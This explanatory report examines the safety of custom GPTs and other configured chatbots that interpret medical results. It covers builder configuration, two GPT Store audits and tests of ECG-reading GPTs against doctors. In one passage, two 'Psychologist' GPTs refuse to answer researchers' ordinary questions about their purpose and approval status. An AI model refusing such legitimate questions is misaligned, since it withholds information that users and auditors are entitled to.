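# Safety Risks of Custom GPTs and Other Configured Chatbots Used to Interpret Medical Results

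## How a medical chatbot is configured and what it is asked to interpret

A configured chatbot is an existing language model, called the base model, that someone has adapted to one purpose by adding instructions, files, tools, data connections or further training. In medicine the purpose is often to interpret results that a person uploads, such as a blood test, a scan report or a heart tracing. The builder is the person or company that adapts the base model, and the platform is the company that supplies the base model or hosts the finished chatbot. The best-known kind is the custom GPT, which a builder makes inside OpenAI's ChatGPT without programming and may publish in a public catalogue, the GPT Store. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, counted 6,233 medical custom GPTs in the store in January 2026. Other builders sell a wrapper, an app or website that passes the user's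 questions to another company's model and presents the answers under its own name.

Asking a chatbot about one's health is now common in the United States. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Nineteen per cent had used it to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses, and 13% of all adults had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. In a June poll, KFF (2026) put monthly use at 29%, up from 17% two years earlier. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report similar figures in the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% of adults ever use chatbots for health, 20% to help understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.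 These polls count all chatbots together, so the share of people who use a specially configured one remains unknown.

Some people turn to chatbots because their test results arrive before they can discuss them with a provider, which 28% of the health users in KFF's March poll gave as a major reason. The public is also wary of AI working without supervision. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that about half or more of Americans would accept AI analysing and explaining scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the work, but people who use a chatbot at home to interpret a lab report have no such reviewer.

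### What a builder can change

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given everything in its input. How well it predicts depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes those weights. A builder's other tools change only the input the model receives with the user's question, not its weights.

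System instructions, the simplest of these tools, are text that the builder writes once and the model receives before every conversation. Users usually don't see them. For a chatbot that reads ECGs (electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), the instructions might be: "You are an experienced cardiologist. State the rate and rhythm, list any abnormality, then explain it in plain language."

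Knowledge files are reference documents. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* lists a limit of 20 files per custom GPT, each up to 512 MB. Chatbots usually draw on such files through retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the user's question and adds them to the input, and the model writes its answer from them. The quality of the answer is therefore limited by the quality of the search. OpenAI warns builders that complex layouts make files harder to use, which matters for clinical guidelines because much of their content is in tables and flow charts.

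Web search works similarly but uses live pages, so the quality of the sources varies from one question to the next. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 71% of medical GPTs had web search enabled. About 30% could also run code, which helps much more when a user uploads a recording as a file of numbers than as a photograph.

Actions are calls to an outside service. An Action could send an ECG to a specialised analysis program and bring back its measurements, giving the chatbot an ability that its base model lacks. Such arrangements must be rare, since only 2.7% of the medical GPTs had any Action. The user also has to trust the outside service, because OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that the company does not audit or control how those services use or store data.

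OpenAI's editor for custom GPTs does not offer fine-tuning. Builders who want it use a programming interface or an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Ogundoyin and colleagues compared the medical GPTs with ten open models, including ChatDoctor, which was trained on conversations between patients and doctors, and PMC-LLaMA, which was trained on biomedical papers. On an automatic score of factual accuracy from 0 to 1, the custom GPTs reached 0.92 and the best open model 0.65. The open models date from 2022 to 2024 and most are small, so the gap is weak evidence of how fine-tuning would affect a current model. It does show that training on medical text does not guarantee that a model will outperform a strong general one.

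A medical name adds even less. OpenAI lists the name and description as user-facing fields, which determine how a GPT appears and how easily people find it. Ogundoyin and colleagues give "Instant Diagnosis AI" and "Cancer Risk Estimator" as examples of names that can lend a chatbot unearned clinical authority. An instruction to act as a cardiologist changes the model's vocabulary and can draw out knowledge it already has, for instance by making it work out the heart rate before it names the rhythm. But if the model cannot measure the gap between two heartbeats in a picture, the instruction will only make it describe that gap in a cardiologist's language without having measured it.

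Finding out whether a given chatbot can measure that gap requires testing it on a few hundred tracings whose diagnoses are already known. The editor has a preview window where the builder can try some prompts and check tone and accuracy, and a hobbyist may well do no further testing. Builders cannot see users' conversations with their GPTs, which makes later problems hard for them to notice.

A good result from testing a custom GPT would also go out of date, because when OpenAI withdraws a model, it automatically switches the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one. OpenAI withdrew several models during 2026, including the GPT-5.1 models, which it removed from both ordinary chats and custom GPTs on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could still use withdrawn models, so a wrapper could keep running on one that ChatGPT no longer offered.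 The builder of a custom GPT can recommend a model, but users with a choice of models can pick another, so two people who open the same "ECG expert" on the same day may get readings from different models.

OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement of custom GPTs for 11 December 2026, with extensions into February 2027 for some organisations. As of early December, signed-in ChatGPT users can still open existing ones, but holders of personal accounts can no longer create or publish any. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* points builders to plugins, which also combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. Google is replacing its equivalent, Gems, with "skills", and Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills* describes the same basic format on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, a file of instructions accompanied by reference files. Chatbots will therefore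 still be configured in much the same way after custom GPTs are retired, but individual chatbots may change in the move. Komando (2026), in *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems*, notes that neither the chosen model nor the Actions carry over. An ECG reader that relied on an outside analysis program would lose that program but keep the same instructions.

### What people upload

A health signal is any data about a body that needs interpretation. Some signals reach the user already largely interpreted. For example, a radiologist has examined a scan and written a report of what it shows. A chatbot that explains the report is translating medical language into everyday language. It can still mistranslate, leave out the important line or make a harmless finding sound alarming, but the user or a doctor can check the explanation against the report.

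When given the scan itself or an ECG tracing, the chatbot also has to do the specialist's job of finding any abnormality before explaining it, and a lay user has nothing to check the reading against. Language models can be good at explaining findings but poor at detecting them in images, and a user cannot tell from a fluent explanation which ability the answer depended on.

The laboratory measures the values in a blood test and usually prints a reference range beside each, but what they mean depends on the patient's age, medicines, earlier results and the reason for the test. A custom GPT can't use ChatGPT's saved memory or previous chats, so it can take last year's result into account only if the user supplies it again in each new conversation.

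Many smartwatches can record an ECG of about 30 seconds and attach an automatic label such as "sinus rhythm" (the normal pattern) or "atrial fibrillation" (a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke). The tracing shows the heart's electrical activity from one viewpoint, while a standard hospital ECG shows it from twelve. A user may upload the label, the tracing or both.

### How an error travels

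In an invented case, Anna is 66 and has felt her heart flutter on and off for a week. She records an ECG on her watch and sends it to a chatbot advertised as an expert at reading ECGs. She does have atrial fibrillation.

The recording is the first possible source of error. Her strap is loose and she is moving her arm, so the line wavers. In a normal rhythm, a small bump called a P wave comes before each beat. Atrial fibrillation has no P waves, but their absence is hard to see on such an unsteady line. If the fluttering had stopped an hour earlier, even a perfect recording would have shown a normal rhythm.

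Anna then converts the recording to an image. The watch stored several hundred voltage measurements a second, but she sends a screenshot, which cuts off the last ten seconds, the watch's own label and the small print that gives the scale. An ECG usually runs at 25 millimetres per second, so beats 20 millimetres apart are 0.8 seconds apart, which makes 75 beats a minute. Some countries use 50 millimetres per second, and a reader who assumed that speed would get 150 beats a minute from the same image. The platform may also shrink the image before the model receives it, which blurs thin lines.

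The model now reads the picture. The telling sign in Anna's tracing is that the gaps between beats vary without a pattern, though by only a few millimetres. The chatbot reports a normal sinus rhythm at 75 beats a minute and adds that P waves are visible before every beat. The claim about P waves is a hallucination, a fluent claim that is false or has no basis in the source.

When the chatbot explains the result, the builder's careful work ends up misleading the user. The knowledge files include a sound guideline on atrial fibrillation, but the search now retrieves passages that fit a normal rhythm. Those passages are accurate, but they don't describe Anna's heart.

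Anna follows up with a leading question, asking whether the fluttering could be stress. The chatbot's earlier answer is now part of the input, so its next reply builds on that answer. Anna's left hand went weak for a few minutes on Tuesday, a possible warning of stroke. She does not mention it because she sees no connection, and the chatbot does not ask.

The last step is hers. She cancels the doctor's appointment she had made for Thursday.

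If each of these six steps went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would go right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735). In practice, the steps are not independent, and a later step can correct an earlier error. The chatbot could have called the picture too poor to read or asked about other symptoms, and a doctor on Thursday could have repeated the ECG. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Errors also cause false alarms, as when noise in the ECG trace is mistaken for an arrhythmia and a healthy person is sent to an emergency department.

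### Measuring how often a chatbot is wrong

Suppose 1,000 people send a watch ECG to the same chatbot and 50 of them have atrial fibrillation. The results, invented for illustration, are these:

| | Has atrial fibrillation | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reports it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Chatbot does not report it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects, which here is 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, which is 855 of 950, or 90%. Only 40 of the 135 people who receive the alarming answer, about 30%, have the condition, even though both figures sound respectable. Among young adults, of whom perhaps one in 1,000 has the condition, the same chatbot would raise about 125 false alarms for every true one.

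Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead badly. This chatbot scores 89.5%, but one that told all 1,000 people their rhythm was normal would score 95% without detecting any abnormal rhythms. A builder who advertises "95% accurate" without giving sensitivity and specificity has therefore told the user very little.

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the condition needs, so it is an error in the advice rather than the diagnosis. Suppose 20 of the 50 people with atrial fibrillation also have symptoms that call for same-day care, and the chatbot tells five of them to book a routine appointment. The under-triage rate among urgent cases is then 25%. Some of those five may have received the right diagnosis, since a chatbot can correctly identify atrial fibrillation and still advise waiting. The denominator matters here too, because the same five errors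 among all 1,000 users give a rate of 0.5%.

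## Medical chatbots in the GPT Store: two audits

Two research groups have searched the GPT Store for medical chatbots. In September 2024, Chu, Modi and colleagues examined how builders described their chatbots and whether any approval or evidence supported them (*Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, 2025). In January 2026, Ogundoyin and colleagues collected a much larger set and asked 1,500 of the chatbots medical questions. Neither group gave a chatbot an ECG, a scan or a blood test to read, so their findings concern the market for these tools more than how well the tools read what people upload.

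### Professional titles and missing evidence

Chu and colleagues searched for 21 terms, including "doctor", "oncologist" and "heart", and found 1,055 GPTs that appeared to inform or assist patients or health professionals. Psychology accounted for 587 of them, general medicine for 247, cancer for 105 and cardiology for 52. No search term named a medical test, so the number of GPTs that interpret results is unknown, though the search found an "Expert in X-Ray and MRI Imaging Analysis". Most were meant at least partly for lay people, with 589 addressing patients alone and 338 both patients and professionals.

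The names or descriptions of 624 GPTs included a professional title. The most common were "Therapist" (170), "Psychologist" (139) and "Doctor" (104). Eleven had a cardiologist title, including an "AI Cardiologist" that offered "heart disease detection, diagnosis, and patient support". Many countries restrict who may call themselves a doctor, but a builder needed no medical qualification to use that title in a GPT's name.

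The researchers also searched the lists of approved or registered medical devices in the United States, the European Union and Australia, and found none of the 1,055 GPTs. Absence from these lists does not make a GPT unlawful. Software needs approval only if it counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

Chu and colleagues then questioned the ten most-used GPTs about their purpose, regulatory status and supporting research. Two, both with "Psychologist" in their names, refused to answer. None of the other eight cited specific research showing that it was safe. All eight responses stated that the GPT had no regulatory approval, and seven included an argument that it did not need approval.

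Those replies are weak evidence about whether any research exists. A GPT's answers about its own testing can draw only on its training data, instructions and files, so it might have no answer even if its builder had run a careful study. But users can't easily find such a study either. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists a description, a category, ratings and the builder's profile as things a GPT's public page can show, but it does not list test results.

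The ten GPTs accounted for more than 300,000 of roughly 360,000 conversations. About 55% of all conversations were with one of them, an emotional support chatbot called "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)". Chu and colleagues did not test any GPT's accuracy. They expect that some of the GPTs are useful and outside regulators' scope. Outside the store, a website called Doctronic, which offered a "personal AI-powered doctor", had already passed 2.6 million conversations, about seven times the total for all 1,055 GPTs.

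### A large catalogue with few users

Sixteen months later, Ogundoyin and colleagues searched the store with 171 medical keywords. They collected 9,245 GPTs in three days and removed 3,012 by hand as irrelevant, leaving 6,233. Some of the rise from 1,055 is due to the far wider search, so the number of medical GPTs did not necessarily grow sixfold.

About 86% of these GPTs had 100 conversations or fewer, and 27% had fewer than ten. Another 15 GPTs had more than 100,000 conversations each, or at least 1.5 million in total. Because usage is so uneven, the share of GPTs with a fault can differ greatly from the share of conversations that the fault affects.

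Some builders also published far more medical GPTs than others. While 3,346 of the GPTs came from builders with only one medical GPT, a single builder had published 690, or 11% of the total. If that builder reused the same instructions, a mistake in them could recur in hundreds of GPTs under different names.

OpenAI's limits on prompts made it impractical to test every GPT, so the researchers chose the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 at random from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom. The most-used GPTs make up two thirds of the sample but only about a sixth of the catalogue. This is a sensible way to study the GPTs people actually encounter, but percentages from the sample can't be read as percentages of the whole store.

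### Four scores for accuracy

The test questions came from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions that each describe a patient in a few sentences and ask for a diagnosis or a similar decision. The researchers entered them through ChatGPT's ordinary web interface and repeated each question five times to see how much the answers varied. It is unclear how many different questions each GPT received. One passage of the paper describes a single clinical scenario asked five times, while another refers to "diagnostic questions" in the plural. If there was only one scenario, the scores depend heavily on which one the researchers picked, because repeating it measures how consistent the GPT's answers are, not how well it handles other diseases.

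Four scores followed, and only one of them addresses medical truth directly.

G-Eval uses another language model to grade answers. Here Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on consistency with the question, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability of citations and soundness of reasoning. The final score is the mean of the five. An answer with full marks on everything except citations, where it got 0, would therefore score (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. An answer with a factual error could in principle get the same score if it did well on the other four criteria.

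BARTScore measures how probable the answer's wording is, given the text of the question. The score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of probabilities calculated by BART, a smaller language model. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. If the weights produce an average, as the size of the figures suggests, a score of −3.5 corresponds to a probability of about 3% for each word or part of a word (e⁻³·⁵ ≈ 0.03).

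Cosine similarity also compares the answer with the question. A model trained on biomedical text turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

Neither of these comparisons uses the correct answer. Suppose a question describes a 66-year-old woman with a fluttering heart and an irregular pulse. One chatbot repeats her age and symptoms at length and concludes that she is having a panic attack. Another correctly replies, "Atrial fibrillation." The wrong answer shares far more with the question, so it could easily score better on both measures.

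Semantic entropy is meant to measure uncertainty. The formula is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, and a lower total indicates a more confident and stable answer. A chatbot that confidently makes the same mistake five times would score well. Ogundoyin and colleagues write that they computed the score from these probabilities, but also that they, like ordinary users, had no access to them. They do not explain where the numbers came from.

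The results for the three groups were as follows.

| | 1,000 most used | 250 from the middle | 250 least used |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval below 0.8 | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| BARTScore of −3.5 or better | 42% | 30% | 25% |
| Semantic entropy below 2 | 79% | 33% | 10% |
| Cosine similarity below 0.4 | 37% | 54% | 44% |

In their abstract, the researchers report that 25–30% of the GPTs had low factual accuracy, with the middle and bottom groups at highest risk. But the G-Eval row shows that the middle group did best. The gap between 22% and 25% is about what chance would produce in samples of this size, so the safest reading is that the most popular GPTs were no more accurate than the moderately popular ones. The paper also describes 41% both as the share of GPTs that reached 0.4 on cosine similarity and as the share that fell below it. The group figures match the second description, so about 59%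 reached 0.4.

Five GPTs scored zero on G-Eval because they declined to give medical advice, even though declining may have been the safest response. They were only five of 1,500 cases, so they barely affect the overall result.

The researchers checked 300 of the GPTs by hand and agreed with the automatic scores in 90.5–94% of cases. They used the same four measures, so the check supports the scoring but does not show that the measures detect medical errors.

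The average G-Eval score was 0.92, and about seven in ten GPTs scored at least 0.9. Most medical GPTs therefore gave good answers to written exam questions, but perhaps a quarter gave answers in which the examiner model detected some flaw. The published averages do not show how many of those flaws were wrong diagnoses and how many were missing references. The researchers did not put the same questions to ChatGPT without added instructions, so their results cannot show whether the builders' work made the answers better or worse.

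Exam questions also skip most of the process that went wrong with Anna's ECG, because someone has already taken the history, read the tests and written the findings in clear medical language. A high score therefore does not show that a GPT can detect an irregular heartbeat in a screenshot or would ask about a weak left hand.

The comparison with ten open medical models is weak because those models are old and mostly small. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that the open models were more reliable than the custom GPTs in some respects, partly because their average BARTScore was slightly better (−3.53 against −3.63). But one row of the results is probably a copying error, because two of the open models, MedAlpaca and Apollo, have identical results to four decimal places on three of the four measures, which would hardly ever happen with different models. Without those two, the open group's average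 falls to −4.00, and the custom GPTs score better.

The scores will also become outdated as OpenAI replaces the underlying models. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) put 50 health questions to OpenAI's models through both the ChatGPT app and the programming interface that developers use. The answers differed most in readability, formatting and how they encouraged the user to continue, and several of these differences reversed direction when the underlying model changed. The differences between the two interfaces support the decision to test GPTs through the one that patients see.

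### Why ratings do not reveal accuracy

A person choosing among several thousand medical GPTs will probably look at how many people use each one and what those users think of it. OpenAI encouraged this from the store's launch in January 2024, when it invited users in *Introducing the GPT Store* to browse a leaderboard of popular and trending GPTs. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) describes how the store kept featuring the same heavily used GPTs in each category, which brought them more users and raised their conversation counts.

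Ogundoyin and colleagues tested whether popularity correlated with accuracy among the 1,000 most-used GPTs. The correlation between conversation counts and the G-Eval score was −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that two quantities do not rise or fall together. Correlations between the numbers of positive and negative reviews and all four scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.07. Correlations this close to zero do not support the researchers' claim, made in their discussion, that less reliable GPTs often received more positive feedback.

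The researchers attribute the near-zero correlation to users being unable to recognise errors, but it could also come from the G-Eval scores themselves, which are bunched near the top of the scale and may rest on very few questions. Noisy scores with little spread will correlate weakly with almost anything.

Star ratings also give patients little help in choosing a GPT. Only 573 of the 6,233 GPTs had any rating, and of those, 536 averaged four stars or more and just two averaged below three. A patient who compares two "blood test experts" will therefore usually find either no ratings or high ones.

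Evidence from ordinary health apps supports the researchers' explanation. *Don't judge a book or health app by its cover* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings and downloads of 881 Android health apps with scores from trained reviewers, who answered about 300 mostly yes-or-no questions on each app. The correlation between user ratings and overall quality was −0.02. Apps with four stars or more had a median score of 47 out of 100 for professional and clinical assurance, while apps with three to four stars had 56. The scores came from ORCHA, a company that assesses health apps and employs some of the study's authors, so it has an interest in showing that user ratings are not enough. However, its reviewers used a fixed list of questions, and a third reviewer settled any disagreement between the first two.

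*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) also provides direct evidence that lay people struggle to notice bad medical answers. The researchers had a language model answer 150 questions from an online medical forum, and four physicians judged 44% of the answers to be of low accuracy. The researchers then ran experiments with 300 people, using a mixture of doctors' answers, good AI answers and poor AI answers. Participants who tried to tell which answers came from a doctor were right about half the time, no better than chance. On average, participants found the poor AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they were just as likely to follow them.

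The model in that experiment is several years old, and current models make fewer errors. Users still have trouble spotting errors, because nothing in a fluent wrong answer shows that it is wrong. A user who rates a GPT at the end of a conversation is judging whether it was clear, quick and kind. They may learn whether it was right only weeks later, at a clinic, and few people will go back to change their rating by then.

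### What it means to break the store's rules

In the 2026 audit, the researchers classified 49.8% of the sampled GPTs as violating OpenAI's usage policies. For this figure, they assessed only what builders had written, not the chatbots' answers. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, along with the policies, which they had rewritten as concrete criteria. The model gave each GPT a risk score for misuse. A standard clustering method then split the scores into two groups at 0.45, and the researchers counted every GPT above that threshold as non-compliant.

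The rewritten criteria are broad and forbid health consultation, including suggesting diagnoses and interpreting lab results. A GPT whose description reads "Upload your blood test and I will explain it" could break that rule by its description alone, even if its answers are careful. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's own wording is vague, for instance on whether a disclaimer makes a difference, and that they had to settle such questions themselves.

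Their four categories also overlap. Unqualified personal health advice appears under health consultation, privacy infringement and, as unlicensed medical advice, illicit activity. A GPT whose builder wrote a single sentence offering a diagnosis could therefore be flagged for all three. This may be why nearly all the flagged GPTs had two or three violations and very few had one.

The most-used GPTs were flagged most often, at 54% of the top 1,000, compared with 48% of the middle group and 34% of the bottom group. This may be because little-used GPTs have less detailed descriptions, which give the examiner model less to flag, rather than because builders of popular GPTs behave worse. The sample over-represents the most-used GPTs, so the rate for the whole catalogue is probably below 49.8%. If the other two groups are typical of the rest, it is between 37% and 49%.

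Ogundoyin and colleagues report that people who checked a fifth of the cases agreed with the automatic verdict 89.5–92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so it cannot be higher than the plain percentage, and one of the two figures must be wrong. Even the lower figure is respectable, since it means that people who read the same descriptions with the same criteria mostly reached the same conclusion.

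The researchers describe much of this misuse as deliberate, but a GPT's name and description can't prove intent. A hobbyist may call a project "Medical Diagnosis Assistant" without having read the policy. It is fair to conclude that roughly half of the sampled GPTs openly offered services that a strict reading of OpenAI's rules prohibits, and the store listed them anyway. OpenAI states that it may check GPTs automatically before publication, so either those checks missed many of these descriptions or OpenAI reads its own rules more leniently than the researchers do.

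### Health data sent to outside services

The privacy findings, which cover the 170 medical GPTs with Actions, are easier to verify because a privacy policy link either works or does not. Connections to outside services seem to be rarer among medical GPTs than elsewhere in the store. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found third-party services behind 109 of 500 GPTs of all kinds (22%). The share among medical GPTs was 2.7%, but the two studies chose their samples differently.

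OpenAI requires every public Action to have a valid link to a privacy policy. Ogundoyin and colleagues could open a policy for only 73 of the 170 GPTs, or 43%. For 62 of the remaining 97, they found no outside web domain listed. The other 35 listed a domain but no usable policy: 13 had a broken link, 11 pointed to a service that no longer ran, eight led to a company's general website, and three led to an address that did not exist. Some of these links may have worked when the GPTs were published and failed later, which a check made only at publication would miss.

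Seven GPTs had working links to policies that had nothing to do with them. The researchers extracted the text of 38 policies and had Gemini 3.1 Pro score them. Nearly 70% scored below the same 0.45 threshold. The policies often did not say who receives the data, what tracking takes place or what rights the user has. The sample is small and the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a manual check of all 38 policies largely agreed with the scores.

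Few people may have used these GPTs. Those without adequate privacy documents averaged 984 conversations each, with a range from none to more than 25,000. The missing documents matter most when a user has to approve sending data. OpenAI says ChatGPT may ask for this approval before any information leaves, depending on how the builder has set up the Action. Someone who has just pasted in a blood result must then decide whether to send it to a company whose terms, for more than half of these GPTs, they cannot read.

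## Custom GPTs that read electrocardiograms

Three research groups have tested custom GPTs made to read ECGs, with seemingly contradictory results. One GPT answered 79% of textbook questions correctly, almost as many as emergency specialists, but a GPT with the same name correctly read only 24% of ECGs from real emergency patients.

### What reading an ECG requires

In each beat, a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex follows the P wave as the electrical signal crosses the main pumping chambers. A rounded T wave follows as the chambers recover. Much of reading an electrocardiogram is measurement, and *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh et al., 2026) uses typical limits. If the start of the QRS complex comes more than 200 milliseconds after the start of the P wave, the signal is slow to reach the pumping chambers.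 If the QRS complex is wider than 120 milliseconds, the signal spreads through them slowly.

An error in one ECG measurement can carry over into another. The QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, varies with heart rate, so doctors often correct it by dividing it by the square root of the gap between beats in seconds. At 75 beats a minute, a QT interval of 400 milliseconds becomes 400/√0.8 ≈ 447, just inside the usual limit of 450. A reader who measured the gap little more than a millimetre too short would get 80 beats a minute and a corrected QT interval of 462, and would call a normal ECG abnormal.

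The reader also judges shapes and compares the leads, the twelve viewpoints of a hospital ECG. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally level with the baseline. A rise of a millimetre or two in neighbouring leads can mean a coronary artery is blocked, but inflammation around the heart and some harmless variants also raise the segment. Doctors tell these apart partly by looking for a drop in the segment in leads that view the opposite side of the heart. If a platform shrinks a page 297 millimetres wide to an image 1,000 pixels wide, a one-millimetre rise is about three pixels high.

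Software built for ECGs learns from voltage recordings or from tracings labelled by doctors, whereas a general model learns from a very large mix of text and images. *ChatGPT's Limitations in Athlete ECG Interpretation* (Palermi, Vecchiato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general model does not systematically extract durations and voltages from a tracing. The model can still write that the QRS complex lasts 90 milliseconds, because that value is common in medical texts. The study did not test this explanation directly, but the results are consistent with it.

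### Three tests of custom GPTs

In *Task-specific versus general-purpose AI models in ECG analysis*, Altinbilek, Az and colleagues (2025) used 50 questions from the textbook *150 ECG Cases*. Thirty emergency specialists each answered them once, while a custom GPT called ECG Reader-GPT and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general models, answered them once a day for 30 days. The median score was 41.5 for the specialists and 39.5 for ECG Reader-GPT, a difference that could be due to chance. Catherine Burger's summary of the study for JournalFeed, a digest for physicians, gives GPT-4o's median as 26. ECG Reader-GPT's scores were steady over the 30 days, but every run used the same 50 questions, so its true success rate on questions of this kind could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower than in this test.

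Çamkıran and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence (ChatGPT) ready to evaluate ECG in real life?*, gave 107 cases to three custom GPTs and two cardiologists. GPT-ECGReader got 58% right, GPT-ECGAnalyzer and GPT-ECGInterpreter got 63% each, and the cardiologists got 92.5%. The best and worst GPTs differed by only five cases, so the study gives no reason to prefer one of them. The cardiologists did better on simple, intermediate and complex cases, but on normal ECGs the difference was not statistically significant. Their advantage was in abnormal rhythms and structural heart disease, where a wrong answer matters most.

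Umit and colleagues used ECGs from 72 patients in one hospital's emergency department. Ten emergency specialists read each ECG first without clinical information and then with the patient's history. ECG Reader-GPT read the same ECGs in ten separate sessions. Two cardiologists marked all the answers against a prepared key, without knowing whether a doctor or the chatbot had given them. The specialists got 77% right without the history and 79% with it, while the GPT got 24% and 27%. The GPT performed consistently across sessions, so asking again would probably not have helped much.

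| | ECGs | Custom GPTs | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altinbilek and colleagues | 50 textbook questions | 79% | 83% |
| Çamkıran and colleagues | 107 cases of graded difficulty | 58–63% | 92.5% |
| Umit and colleagues | 72 emergency patients | 24%, or 27% with history | 77%, or 79% with history |

### Why the scores differ so much

The specialists' score fell from 83% on the textbook test to 77% on the emergency test, while ECG Reader-GPT's fell from 79% to 24%. Harder ECGs cannot fully explain the chatbot's drop, because they should be harder for doctors too. Unless the GPTs in the two tests were very different products, something about the textbook test helped the chatbot far more than the doctors.

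The textbook questions were multiple-choice, but lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. If each question had five options, a chatbot that could read 24% of the ECGs and guessed the rest would score about 39% (0.24 + 0.76/5). A chatbot can also look for the abnormalities listed in the options and use any details about the patient to help rule some of them out.

A test with the same textbook suggests that a model can answer many ECG questions from their wording alone. *Comparing DeepSeek and GPT-4o in ECG interpretation* (Günay, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) used 40 of the book's ECGs. GPT-4o had a median score of 27, and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had 22. Soubh and colleagues left DeepSeek out of their own study because they concluded, based on the model's own output, that its chat version could only extract text from images. That is weak evidence, but if it was true, and already true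 when Günay and colleagues ran their test in early 2025, DeepSeek got more than half the answers right without seeing the ECG tracings.

The researchers also did not know how the builder had made ECG Reader-GPT, so Burger raises the possibility that it had learned from the same textbook. The builder could have uploaded the book, or notes based on it, as a knowledge file. The book could also have been in the base model's training data. But if ECG Reader-GPT ran on GPT-4o, that training would have helped plain GPT-4o too, which got only 26 questions right. A knowledge file is therefore the more likely source of any overlap, though good instructions may account for some of the lead. New questions based on unpublished ECGs would show whether the lead depended on the textbook.

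The same doubt applies to tests that use public teaching material. In the *Pilot Study Comparing Emergency Physician and Artificial Intelligence-supported Interpretations of Electrocardiograms*, ChatGPT-4 agreed with an experienced physician on 18 of 20 ECGs. All 20 came from two open teaching collections, so the model's training data may have included both the ECGs and the answers.

Textbooks also tend to use clear examples. *Evaluating GPT-4's role in critical patient management in emergency departments* reports that GPT-4 read simple, textbook-like ECGs more accurately than complex rhythms or subtle signs of poor blood supply. Emergency patients often have several abnormalities at once, and some have unsteady tracings because they are in pain or short of breath. Both the specialists and the GPT did worse on the ECGs that Umit and colleagues classed as difficult.

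Marking could widen the gap further. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but a free-text answer might correctly name atrial fibrillation and miss a raised ST segment, and whether it earns the mark depends on the marking key. Under a strict key, a chatbot that tends to offer one plausible finding where a specialist lists three would lose marks.

Finally, the two tested chatbots called ECG Reader-GPT and the one called GPT-ECGReader may be different tools. Separate builders can choose nearly identical names, and a builder can rewrite a chatbot's instructions without changing its name.

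The emergency study is the most relevant of the three for someone deciding whether to trust such a GPT with their own ECG, because it used real patients and blinded marking. But it tested only one chatbot at one hospital, so the 24% figure is more a warning about that GPT than an estimate for all such GPTs.

### Newer general models

Tests of plain general models show what the builder of an ECG reader has to work with.

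In the summer of 2025, Soubh and colleagues tested six chatbots on ECGs from 70 consecutive patients in a German heart rhythm ward. They wrote a prompt that resembled careful system instructions. In it they gave the scale of the tracing, asked for a lead-by-lead analysis, and told the models not to rely on "pattern-matching shortcuts". Each model answered nine questions per ECG, or 630 in all. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 493 correct answers (78.3%). Based on the counts in the paper, a chatbot that always gave the most common answer to each question, in effect "normal", would have got 497 right, because most of the findings were uncommon.

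Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on people with and without each finding, so a chatbot that always answers "normal" scores 50%. ChatGPT-5 scored 61.8%, and the weakest model 50.1%. Nine of the ECGs showed atrial fibrillation, the condition in Anna's case, and no model detected more than one. The hospital printed its ECGs at 50 millimetres per second, which may have lowered the scores of models trained mostly on ECGs printed at the other speed.

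*Accuracy of GPT-5 and GPT-4o in diagnosing STEMI from 12-Lead ECGs* (Kokulu, Akay and Sert, 2026) covers a single emergency, STEMI, which is a heart attack that raises the ST segment of the ECG. The study used ECGs from 117 people with a confirmed STEMI and 117 people of the same age and sex who had chest pain but no STEMI. GPT-5 detected 85.5% of the STEMIs, about as many as the doctors did. It also reported a STEMI in 45.6% of the people without one, compared with 7.7% for cardiologists and 13.1% for emergency specialists.

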